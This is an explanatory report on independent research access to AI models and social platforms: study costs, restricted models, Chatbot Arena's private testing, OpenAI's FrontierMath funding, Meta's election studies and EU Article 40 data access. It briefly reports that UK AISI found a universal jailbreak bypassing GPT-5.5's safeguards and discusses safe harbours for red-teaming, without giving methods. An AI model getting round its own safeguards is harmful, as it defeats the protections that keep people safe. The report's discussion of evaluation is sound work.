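Company rules also make this research harder, because testing a safeguard means sending the requests it is supposed to stop. In 2024 Anthropic's policy banned sexually explicit content and political campaigning, among other things, so a researcher testing whether Claude would write campaign propaganda had to ask for banned content. Anthropic used Clio to find many accounts sending Claude the same elaborate prompt for explicit role-play, and removed them after an investigation. An academic experiment that sends one template thousands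 of times could look very similar at first. Anthropic's classifiers had also wrongly flagged harmless programming questions related to security, so researchers could attract attention without breaking any rule.

### What a study costs

Prices vary greatly between models, but one published price can show what determines the cost. In April 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI charged $0.95 per million input tokens and $4.00 per million output tokens for Kimi K2.6, an open-source model. The two studies below are hypothetical.

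| | Chat study | Agent study |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 2,000 questions in 5 languages, each asked 10 times | 200 tasks, each attempted 5 times |
| Number of runs | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Tokens per run | 500 in, 1,500 out | 5 million in, 50,000 out |
| Input cost | 50 million tokens × $0.95 = $47.50 | 5 billion tokens × $0.95 = $4,750 |
| Output cost | 150 million tokens × $4.00 = $600 | 50 million tokens × $4.00 = $200 |
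| Total | $647.50 | $4,950 |

The agent study costs over seven times as much as the chat study, with a hundredth of the runs, because an agent rereads its growing record at each step. Discounts for repeated text would reduce this cost. On a model ten times as expensive, the chat study would cost about $6,500 and the agent study nearly $50,000. A university group could often afford the first but might struggle with the second, especially if it compared several models or repeated the work after each release.

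Invited evaluators can use far more than this. The Hugging Face investigation, for example, had $400,000 worth of free access. Academics can also apply for free credits, but the provider sets the terms.

### Models that no fee opens

Some models are not for sale to the public. In April 2026 Anthropic was limiting its Mythos model to chosen organisations because of the model's hacking abilities. Transformer reported that these were American organisations and the UK's AI Security Institute, and that central banks and intelligence agencies elsewhere worried about being left behind. Within the US government, the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos, while the agency responsible for civilian cybersecurity reportedly lacked it.

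OpenAI released its similarly capable GPT-5.5 to everyone that month, but reserved the riskiest cyber abilities for users it had vetted under a programme called Trusted Access. This was better for researchers, who could at least test the public version. It also made the safeguards more important, because nothing else kept the public from using those abilities.

UK AISI found a universal jailbreak, a general method of bypassing the safeguards, in six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this. Although UK AISI was one of the organisations chosen for access, it could not properly test the final version, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's statement that the fix worked.

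Restricting access to a model that can break into corporate networks is easy to justify, but it means almost nobody can check the company's account of how dangerous the model is. Sam Altman, whose company competes with Anthropic, called the warnings about Mythos "fear-based marketing", and an academic without access had no way to find out whether he was right.

### A safe harbour for good-faith research

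A safe harbour would protect researchers who test models in good faith from lawsuits and from losing their accounts. Adan and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Longpre and colleagues, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, as an example of the calls for one. Researchers could test something sensitive without risking the access they already pay for, though they would not get any new data.

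The main objection to a safe harbour for researchers is the risk of misuse. Anyone can claim to be a researcher, so a company that could not penalise people who made that claim would struggle to enforce its rules. Criminals can also use the jailbreaks that researchers publish. A workable safe harbour would therefore need conditions, such as requiring researchers to report a jailbreak privately before publishing it and to use it only for testing. The company should not be the only judge of who meets these conditions, because it could then withdraw protection from researchers who embarrass it.

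Companies already accept a limited form of this. OpenAI, for example, has offered a bounty for universal jailbreaks of its biology safeguards. But the company decides which safeguards people may attack under a bounty, and this one doesn't protect a researcher studying political manipulation or advice to teenagers.

Privacy is a much weaker objection to letting researchers test models than to giving them usage logs. A researcher who tests a model mostly creates new conversations and doesn't need to see anyone else's. The exception is a test of whether a model will reveal other people's data, and a safe harbour could require the researcher to stop and report as soon as it does.

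### Who is able to evaluate

Legal protection is of little use to researchers who cannot run the tests. Adan and colleagues examined twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and rated only two as highly independent. These were a Ugandan speech-recognition project with a foundation grant and a South African project that used its university's hardware and volunteer labour, and both controlled their own resources. Projects that designed their own tests but relied on others for computing or model access were rated partially independent at most. This is partly true by definition, as Adan and colleagues admit, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence.

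Uhura, one of the partly independent projects, tested OpenAI and Anthropic models in African languages. It used free credits from OpenAI, and several of its authors had ties to a model provider. IrokoBench, another partly independent project, combined support from five short-term sources, each with its own application. The five benchmarking projects, which include IrokoBench, documented no access to a closed model's internals or to any pre-release version, so they could report findings only after the company had decided to release the model.

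More computers alone would not fix this. A study of AI and fetal ultrasound used scans from hospitals in five African countries and ran on a single consumer-grade graphics card, yet researchers elsewhere designed it and did the analysis. National income does not fully explain the problem either, since Canada, like Kenya, had no documented role in running the models in any of three joint tests by government institutes. In the third test, the automated graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the Kenyan staff who could have spotted errors in Kiswahili did not control the graders.

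Adan and colleagues want AI developers and cloud providers to offer renewable, multi-year access, including access to model internals where an evaluation needs it. Researchers could then follow a model through its updates instead of testing it once and running out of credits. The provider would still decide who qualifies, unless a public body or a foundation paid for the access and chose the researchers.

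## Chatbot Arena and FrontierMath: test data shared with the companies being tested

Evaluators hold valuable data too. An AI company that has seen a test's questions, or can privately try several models on it, may score better without building a better model. In 2025 critics said that two well-known AI benchmarks gave some companies this kind of advantage. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, shared private test results and users' prompts with the companies it ranked. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, belonged mostly to OpenAI.

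### How votes become a ranking

On Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena), anyone can type a prompt and get answers from two anonymous models. The user votes for the better answer or declares a tie.

Simply counting wins would be unfair to a model that happened to face strong opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method common in sports rankings. It gives each AI model *i* a strength, π_i, and assumes that

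P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j).

A program then finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. Suppose model A wins 60% of its contests with model B, and B wins two thirds of its contests with model C. A is then 1.5 times as strong as B, and B is twice as strong as C, so A is three times as strong as C and should beat it 75% of the time, even if the two have never been compared directly. Arena publishes the strengths on a scale like that of chess ratings, where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

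The method assumes that the votes are a fair sample of how each model performs, which isn't true if a company can discard its bad results.

### Private tests and unequal data

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analyses records of about 2 million contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Several team members work for Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear less often than its rivals. They disclose this, and their co-authors include researchers at Princeton, Stanford and MIT.

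Arena's public data leaves out private tests, so the team collected its own sample of 5,800 contests between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. The method is rough because models can be wrong about who made them. The team found 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google, one from the startup Reka and none from academic labs. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for images.

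Meta tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing its Llama 4 models. According to the conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the company then made one model public, in second place on the leaderboard. That model was not the one Meta offered for download. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

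Companies also received very different amounts of data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%, and that these two plus Meta and Anthropic received 62.8%. Arena caused some of this difference by showing certain models far more often. A model from OpenAI or Google took part in up to 34% of contests on its busiest day, while Reka's maximum was 3.3%. Access also depended on who hosted the model. A company that runs its own model sees every prompt Arena sends it, whereas a developer whose model runs on someone else's servers could request only 20% of the data involving that model.

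To measure how much Arena data helped, the team trained three copies of a small Cohere model that differed only in the share of their training data that came from Arena. It then had an OpenAI model judge their answers against those of a small Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena.

| Share of training material from Arena | Wins against Llama on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
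|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112%, the paper's widely quoted figure. One likely reason is that Arena's users repeat prompts. About 7% of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January.

Singh and colleagues take the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the gains were specific to Arena. The scores are weaker evidence of this than they seem, because MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions, and practice at writing answers people like would probably not help much with those. A test of open-ended answers to a different group of users would have been more informative.

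### Why the best of several scores is too high

Suppose a company has several identical copies of a model whose true score is 1200. Luck in the voting moves each measured score up or down by 20 points, with equal probability. The company tests the copies in private and publishes only the best result.

| Copies tested | Chance that at least one is lucky | Average published score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1200 |
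| 2 | 75% | 1210 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 1215 |
| 5 | 96.9% | 1219 |

With three copies, for example, the published score is 1220 seven times out of eight and 1180 otherwise, so it averages 1215 even though no model has improved.

The error shrinks as Arena collects new votes. If the lucky score was based on 2,000 votes and Arena adds 2,000 more after release, the 15-point excess falls to about 7.5 points. After 6,000 new votes, it is below 4.

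Real variants also differ in quality. If a company has three variants whose true scores are 1180, 1200 and 1220, private testing helps it find the best one, and the published score of 1220 is accurate. A rival with three variants of the same quality but only one attempt would have to guess which to submit, and would score 1200 on average. The leaderboard would show an average gap of 20 points between two companies that are equally good at building models.

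Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model to Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models ranked between them.

### Arena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes most of the findings, some more successfully than others.

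Singh and colleagues had used a simulation to argue that private testing could add around 100 points. Arena's best objection is that this figure depended on an arbitrary assumption about how widely the variants' scores would spread. The paper by Singh and colleagues is also inconsistent, giving about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Arena's own estimate is around 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. Arena thus concedes that the bias exists, and 11 points can be worth several places where models' scores are close together.

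Arena was also right that ArenaHard is not the same as Arena, since ArenaHard has a fixed list of questions and no human voters. The training experiment therefore shows that Arena data helps with Arena-style prompts, but it doesn't show how much the data would raise a model's leaderboard score.

Arena replied that the scores of the two identical copies were within each other's margins of error. This is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that can pick its best score benefits from that random variation.

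The dispute over open models is mostly a misunderstanding. Arena objected that open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard's data, not 8.8%, but the lower figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights but not everything else, brings the paper's own total to 38.6%. Neither figure refutes the complaint that four companies received most of the data. Arena explains that it shows the best models more often to make the site more enjoyable, and that large labs have many of them.

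Arena denied favouring anyone. It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as Arena had room for, and that Cohere itself had tested nine models before release in 2025. However, Arena promised to state "explicitly" in future that everyone could test several variants, which suggests that its policy had not made this clear and that smaller labs may not have known about the option.

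In a statement quoted by The Decoder, Arena defended private testing, arguing that if it helps models suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". It may be positive for a company trying to improve its product, but it is less helpful for someone using the leaderboard to compare companies, who needs to know how many attempts each one had.

### What Arena has changed since

Arena changed its rules within a month of the dispute and has revised them several times since. The table compares the paper's main recommendations with the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, which appears to be the latest version.

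| Recommendation in 2025 | Arena's later policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those from private tests | Private results go only to the company |
| Limit each company to, say, three private variants at a time | Companies may test several, "subject to our system's constraints" |
| Show models at rates that reduce uncertainty in the ranking | Usually equal rates, adjusted for the leaderboard's integrity and users' experience |
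| Remove proprietary and open models in equal proportion | No such rule |
| List every removed model | A public list of retired models |

Arena did not adopt the first two recommendations, which would have done most to stop companies choosing their best score, but it did address the consequences. Under the policy in LMArena (2025), dated 27 May, a score was provisional until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the company had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. Arena now marks the score of any model it first tested anonymously as preliminary until the model has "enough" fresh votes. If a model appears on Arena shortly before its official release, the company must now confirm in writing that the public will get the same model, and Arena removes the score if it finds otherwise. This should catch a repeat of the Llama 4 case, at least when a company puts its model on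 Arena shortly before release.

Arena's policy on publishing data has become less open. In May 2025 LMArena promised that from July it would publish all the votes behind the public leaderboard, so that anyone could reproduce it. The 30 April version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) omits that promise and mentions only "a fraction of the data". Companies that test unreleased models still receive conversation data to help improve them. Academics can apply to an Arena programme for datasets and up to $50,000 per project, but Arena chooses the projects.

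Arena's business has changed even more. It began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and became a company in spring 2025, when it said it hadn't "fully worked out the business model". In September 2025 it launched a paid evaluation service for AI developers and other businesses, which includes samples of users' feedback. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the company was earning at a rate of $100 million a year. This income depends on how much evaluation customers buy, so they can cut back whenever they like. *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* (Roof and Drew) lists OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft among the customers.

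Arena therefore now depends largely on payments from companies it rates, as credit-rating agencies do. This does not mean that customers buy higher rankings, since the public casts the votes and Arena publishes its ranking code. But Arena decides how often each model appears, which models to retire and how much data outsiders can check, and its largest customers have a stake in all three decisions.

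### OpenAI's hold on FrontierMath

FrontierMath raised a simpler problem, because one company had paid for the test. Epoch AI, a research group, announced the benchmark in November 2024 to measure how well AI could do advanced mathematics. Experts wrote new problems for it, so models could not have found the answers on the internet.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned the benchmark's 300 core problems. OpenAI owned them and had the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch was still preparing. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else, so OpenAI's competitors could not practise on them.

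The public learned of this in stages. Epoch's contract barred it from revealing OpenAI's involvement without OpenAI's permission, which OpenAI gave only shortly before announcing its o3 model in December 2024. The 20 December version of the FrontierMath paper acknowledged OpenAI's support, as bruce noted in *bruce s shortform*. Epoch did not explain who owned the problems or who could see the solutions until January 2025, after a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, had drawn attention to the funding.

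Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems also did not know that an AI company was the sponsor. The contract would have allowed Epoch AI to tell them this, so OpenAI was not to blame for the nondisclosure. Epoch admitted that it should have been "more systematic and transparent" with contributors. Some of them might have declined to write problems for an AI company, but they found out too late to do so.

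OpenAI denied using FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3. It also had little time to do so, since work on the problems had begun only around September. But the protection against training on the problems was weak. In the discussion of *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch described it as "a verbal agreement". One reader urged Epoch to get it in writing and offered an even bet that OpenAI would refuse. Even a company that kept such a promise could use its scores on the problems to choose between versions of a model, much as Meta could on Arena.

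### What the held-back problems could show

Epoch's remedy was a set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions, so Epoch could test models on problems whose answers no AI developer had. Withholding the questions too would have achieved little, since any test on OpenAI's servers reveals them to the company. OpenAI could still pay mathematicians to solve the problems, but that would be deliberate and expensive cheating.

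The set of held-back problems did not exist when OpenAI announced o3's score. Epoch's project lead, Elliot Glazer, said in January that he believed the score was accurate, but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test on those problems.

OpenAI reported in December 2024 that o3 solved about 25% of FrontierMath. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10%. The released o3 was not the version OpenAI had tested in December. OpenAI may also have given its version more computing power and better tools, and Epoch used a newer, larger selection of problems. Any of these differences could account for much of the gap, so the gap doesn't prove that OpenAI had trained on the answers. OpenAI's announced score was still a poor guide to the performance customers would get.

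A fairer test for leaked answers would give one model both kinds of problem under the same conditions and check whether it did worse on the held-back ones. Even then, with only 50 held-back problems, the score would depend partly on luck. A model that can solve 10% of such problems would solve 5 on average, but usually anywhere from 1 to 9. The test would probably detect a leak that had raised the model's score on the other problems to 25%, but not one that had raised it to 13%.

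In January 2025 Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to tell the public without being asked. AEF-1 now asks evaluators to disclose this sort of conflict. Epoch's promise also covered future work, including harder problems that OpenAI had already commissioned, but it did not change OpenAI's ownership of the original problems. FrontierMath has since grown to 350 problems, only 12 of them public, according to Our World in Data.

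## Social media data: from company permission to a legal right

Social media researchers depended on companies for their evidence before AI evaluators did. They need to know what users saw and what they did next, and only the platforms have complete records of that. For years the platforms decided which academics could use those records, and in 2023 and 2024 two of the largest cut back the access they had given. Under a European Union law, regulators now decide who gets non-public data, instead of the platforms. Researchers have been able to apply since October 2025, and the law will soon cover ChatGPT.

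### Half the users were missing

In 2018, after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica misused data on tens of millions of Facebook users, two professors founded Social Science One to arrange safer data access for academics. Foundations paid for the research, and academics judged the proposals. Facebook supplied a huge dataset on the web links its users had viewed and shared. In 2021 the company admitted that the American part of the dataset left out about half of its US users, those whose political leanings it could not detect.

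Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found the fault by comparing the data with Facebook's published report on its most widely viewed content. The error was apparently an accident, but by then researchers had spent a long time studying American politics with data that left out the least political half of users.

Social Science One had good arrangements for who chose the researchers and who paid them, but neither helped here because only Facebook was in a position to know that the data was incomplete. Giglietto's check worked because he had a second record to compare with the first, which is also why the message board worked in the Hugging Face investigation.

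### The 2020 election studies

Facebook's next big project involved its own staff much more closely. In August 2020 the company announced that it would work with outside academics to study its effect on the coming US election. It turned to Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University, who had both led committees at Social Science One. They picked the other 15 academics. Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, funded the research but did not pay the academics. Tucker told the journalist Kurt Wagner (2020) that taking no money was "crucial to our independence."

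In some ways the safeguards were stronger than those METR later had at Anthropic. The academics registered their hypotheses and methods in advance, so neither side could quietly drop a test with unwelcome results. They had the final say over the text, and Meta could object only on privacy or legal grounds. Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, observed the whole process and reported on it publicly. But only Meta's employees could handle the raw data, and several of them were co-authors.

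The first four papers came out in July 2023, two years later than planned. Columbia Journalism Review reports that Wagner and several of the researchers said Meta provided virtually all the data they asked for and did not try to influence the work. In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), Meta claimed that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout".

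One of the four papers was *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), by Andrew Guess and colleagues. Facebook and Instagram normally use an algorithm to choose which posts a user sees first. The team randomly assigned about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users who had agreed to take part either to keep the algorithm or to get a feed with the newest posts first. The experiment ran for three months around the election, and surveys measured people's political attitudes and knowledge.

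People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. Yet the team found no significant change in how polarised they were or how much they knew about politics.

This is a solid result about a fairly narrow question. A Just Security essay critical of Meta's publicity for the studies stresses that the changes were subtle and lasted only three months. The experiment changed the feeds of a small number of people while everyone they knew kept the usual one, so it could not show what would happen if Facebook changed the feed for the whole country. It also could not show how years of the algorithm had already affected the participants.

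### "Independence by permission"

Michael Wagner published his assessment of the project in *Science* alongside the papers. In passages that Tech Policy Press quotes in an interview with him, he called the studies rigorous and trustworthy but argued that the project was "not a model for future industry academy collaborations." He believed the research was independent only because Meta had allowed it to be.

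According to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape political views*, Wagner found flaws in the process but concluded that Meta had mostly done what it said it would. He was more worried about problems that Meta's promises didn't cover. The academics relied on Meta's staff to tell them what data existed and how the systems worked, so they couldn't ask for anything they didn't know about. Critics of OpenAI's pilot raised a similar problem.

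Meta also influenced the order of the work. University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?* reports Wagner's account that Meta's researchers expected the feed experiments to show no big effects and pushed to finish those papers first. The first headlines would therefore be reassuring, while another dozen projects were still unfinished. Registered plans protect against hiding or reshaping a result, but they don't control which result the public hears first. It is hard to object to any single step, since somebody has to decide what to finish first, but someone at Meta had a commercial reason to care about the order.

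Nothing obliged Meta to do it again, and it arranged no such partnership for the 2024 election.

### The emergency changes to the feed

A second dispute began in 2024, when Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues argued in *Science* that emergency changes to Facebook's feed algorithm had reduced the amount of misinformation seen by the comparison group, the people who had kept the algorithm. Facebook had made the changes during the experiment to slow the spread of false claims about election fraud.

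Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that untrustworthy sources normally supply 5% of the posts in the algorithmic feed and 4% in the chronological one, and that the emergency measures temporarily cut the first figure to 3%. The experiment would then find more untrustworthy content in the chronological feed (4% against 3%), although that feed normally has less. Readers who took the study to show that Facebook's algorithm usually protects people from misinformation might therefore have believed the opposite of the truth.

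Guess and colleagues stood by their findings and replied that their paper had already acknowledged that a different algorithm could have given different results. That defence is fair, because the measurements were correct for the feed Facebook was running at the time, and Bagchi and colleagues did not show that the finding about polarisation was wrong. But that general caveat was of limited use to readers who did not know how unusual the algorithm had been during those weeks. Tech Policy Press published a commentary complaining that so little was public about Meta's 2020 measures that outsiders had to rely on studies the company had approved.

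Meta could cause this problem without interfering with anyone's analysis, because it ran the system under study and could change it at any time. In this case, its reasons for changing it were fairly good. AI models also change during studies, so an evaluator needs a dated record of changes as well as the data.

The company's help is also of limited value. In a later experiment, researchers studied X's feed without involving the company, which was possible because X lets users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. PsyPost (2026) reports that switching the algorithm on shifted users' political opinions to the right, but switching it off did not reverse the shift. This is compatible with the result of Meta's experiment, which took the algorithm away from people who had been using it for years. The researchers who studied X suspected that first exposure to an algorithm has lasting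 effects, in which case Meta's experiment was unlikely to find much.

### Higher prices and a closed tool

Twitter had been the easiest large platform to study because it let academics download posts for free through its API, an interface that programs use to request data. Twitter began charging for this access in 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company.

| Access in 2023 | Price per month | Posts a researcher could read per month |
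|---|---|---|
| Academic (until the change) | Free | 10 million |
| Basic | $100 | 10,000 |
| Pro | $5,000 | 1 million |
| Enterprise | Reportedly from $42,000 | Reportedly 50 million |

At the Basic level, a researcher would have needed about 83 years to collect as much data as the free allowance had previously provided in one month. Enterprise access cost over $500,000 a year, which few university groups could pay.

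The changes at X quickly disrupted research. Reuters reported that 167 researchers surveyed by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research in 2023 had cancelled 30 projects, stalled 47 and moved 27 to other platforms as a result. The survey probably overstates how common this was, since people whose work had suffered had more reason to answer. But publications also declined. Murtfeldt and colleagues found in *RIP Twitter API* (2024) that the number of studies using Twitter data fell by 13% in 2023, after rising every year since 2006. They expected a further decline because much of the data behind the 2023 papers dated from before the change.

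In August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers had used to see which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, contains some data that CrowdTangle lacked, but users have to apply for access, and most commercial newsrooms do not qualify. Those who are admitted must do most of their analysis inside a controlled environment.

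*Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) gives an example of something that is now difficult to check. Meta agreed in August 2026, subject to a court's approval, to default time limits and restrictions on late-night use for American teenagers. Researchers will need data from Meta to find out whether these measures work. Boutopoulou works for a British taskforce on access to such data, so she has a position to defend. Her question is still a good one, because a company that designs a safety measure under legal pressure should not be the only one able to measure its effect.

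### Article 40, step by step

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts extra duties on online platforms and search engines that at least 45 million people in the EU use each month. There were about 25 of these services in September 2026. Article 40 requires them to share data with researchers through two routes, the more powerful of which covers data that is not public.

1. A researcher applies through an official website, describing the project and the data it needs. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists seven conditions. The researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose the project's funding and be able to keep the data secure. The data must be necessary and proportionate, the research must concern systemic risks in the EU, and the results must be free for the public to read.
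2. A regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator vets the application. Each EU country has one, and the decision belongs to the coordinator of the country where the platform has its EU base. This is usually Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. Researchers may apply through their own country's coordinator, but its opinion does not bind the other. The coordinator has 80 working days, although it can take longer if it gives reasons.
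3. If the coordinator approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" that specifies the data and how the researcher will get it.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA* reproduces the two permitted grounds: the platform does not have the data, or sharing it would seriously endanger the security of the service or confidential information such as trade secrets. The platform must also propose another way to provide access. It can ask for mediation, but the coordinator makes the decision.
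5. The researcher receives the data or, if it is sensitive, analyses it in a secure environment that the platform or a third party runs. The platform must supply documentation and may not restrict the researcher's choice of analytical tools.

The trade secrets ground could be very broad. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which sets out the detailed procedure, is meant to narrow it. Commercial considerations are not an automatic reason to refuse access, and should normally lead only to more secure forms of access. Anthropic also cited commercial sensitivity when it redacted METR's assessment, but it judged that claim itself, whereas a regulator judges the platform's claim under Article 40.

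The Act limits access to research on systemic risks, but it defines those risks fairly broadly. The categories include illegal content, harm to fundamental rights such as media freedom, effects on elections and public security, and risks to public health, children and people's physical and mental well-being. Researchers can also study whether a platform's measures against these risks work. The Act would not give access to a linguist who wants to study slang or to someone interested only in American voters.

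The regulation's examples of data go well beyond what APIs used to offer. They include histories of what individual users saw and did, the results of A/B tests (experiments in which a company shows different users different versions of a feature) and logs of changes to moderation systems. Such data would have helped settle the argument about Facebook's emergency measures.

The regulation also tries to address Wagner's problem of researchers who do not know what to ask for. Platforms must publish catalogues of the data they hold, and researchers may request data that the catalogues leave out. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports that Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS described the catalogues in a talk as underdeveloped and very superficial.

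### The route to public data

The second route covers data that anyone can see on the platform, such as public posts and their view counts. Researchers apply directly to the platform rather than through a regulator, and they do not need to work at a university.

This makes the second route simpler in principle, but the company still controls access. The Weizenbaum Institute found that, in the first year, platforms used inconsistent application forms, stalled on requests and supplied poor data. The table compares both routes with Meta's election studies.

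| | Meta's 2020 studies | Article 40, non-public data | Article 40, public data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the researchers? | Academics whom Meta had approached | A regulator, from those who apply | The platform, applying legal conditions |
| Who pays? | Meta paid for the research but not for the academics' time | The researchers' own funders, whom they must disclose | The researchers' own funders, whom they must disclose |
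| Who can end the access? | Meta | The regulator | The platform, which risks a fine if it breaks the rules |
| Who controls publication? | The academics, after a check by Meta for privacy and legal problems | The researchers, who must publish their results | The researchers |
| Can anyone else check the result? | Partly, because the plans are public, but Meta prepared the data | Only by applying for the same data | Yes, if the platform treats applicants alike |

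The last row shows the main weakness of the route to non-public data. Goanta and Iamnitchi point out that a team will usually be unable to share its data with anyone else, including a journal's peer reviewers. A second team can apply for the same data, which is better than asking the company for a favour, but it must repeat the whole procedure.

### The first applications

Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe in *If at first you don't succeed* how their own application failed. They wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams had helped candidates on TikTok during Romania's 2024 presidential election. The European Commission was already investigating TikTok over election risks, and two of the three team members had taken part in a pilot of the procedure. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the website opened. They asked for public posts that TikTok's API did not reliably supply,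 posts that users had reported, and internal guidelines for moderators.

The Irish coordinator rejected the application on 19 February 2026, finding that it fell short on five of the seven conditions. Among other things, the team had not justified its choice of data and time frames well enough, or shown that it could keep the data secure. It also had not proved that its members were researchers. All three worked at Dutch universities, but their documents were in a language the coordinator does not accept.

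Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves. They had treated the application, a legal procedure that a platform can challenge in court, like a request for a research grant. They now advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers, security staff and data protection officer from the start.

Such strictness is understandable, because the Cambridge Analytica scandal began with an academic who collected Facebook data through a quiz app, and the histories researchers can now request are far more revealing. But the burden falls most heavily on small institutions without a legal department. Researchers are also less sympathetic to objections from platforms, which, as Bruns notes, regularly sell much the same data.

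Other applicants have not got much further. National coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) quotes a Commission official as saying no researcher had yet obtained access. Bruns's notes from 16 September record that coordinators had still not approved any application.

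*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 4 September 2026) appears to contradict this, saying that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch was "already using" vetted access to investigate Google. This may mean only that the group had applied. AlgorithmWatch filed one of the first requests in October 2025, asking how many people still visit websites after a search and how many just read Google's AI-generated summaries.

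A platform could still contest an approved request. Irish law obliges it to provide the data once the coordinator issues a reasoned request, but an article on Mondaq notes that it can appeal in Ireland if it believes the researcher is not entitled to any data. Platforms may also dispute what they have to hand over. Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that neither the Act nor the detailed regulation defines "data", and that platforms take it to mean anonymised, aggregated datasets of their own design. That reading would exclude internal documents and individual histories, although the regulation's own examples include such histories.

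### Fines for withholding public data

The Commission has done more to enforce the route to public data, which opened earlier. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for several breaches of the Act, including obstructing researchers, whom X's terms of service barred from collecting even public data by automated means. On 16 July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to fix this and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026). If X keeps to the plan, researchers' access should improve by mid-January 2027, nearly four years after the company ended free access.

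The Commission has also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok made it too hard for researchers to get public data. Law firm Slaughter and May reports that Meta denies breaking the law and that TikTok sees a conflict between sharing data and the EU's privacy rules. The Commission's regulation is meant to remove that conflict for non-public data by stating that the duty to share is itself a legal basis for processing personal data.

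Enforcement has also become a political fight. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) describes how Republicans in the US House of Representatives published the decision against X and presented it as secret censorship. That is an odd label, because the decision is partly about letting more people see what is on X. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) adds that nearly half of the companies with designated services are not American. Still, the right to data depends on the Commission's willingness to fine American companies, so it is less secure than it looks in the text of the law.

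### ChatGPT comes under the rules

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA). It was the first AI chatbot subject to the Act's strictest rules, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. These rules apply to the service people use, while the EU regulates the models behind it under a separate law, the AI Act.

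From then on, researchers will be able to request non-public data about ChatGPT without OpenAI's invitation. They could ask which websites ChatGPT cites on medical or political questions, how often people click through to those sites, what OpenAI's A/B tests found, or how OpenAI targets the advertisements it has begun to show in Europe. They could also ask about children, whom the Act names as a group at risk and OpenAI left out of its own study of ChatGPT use.

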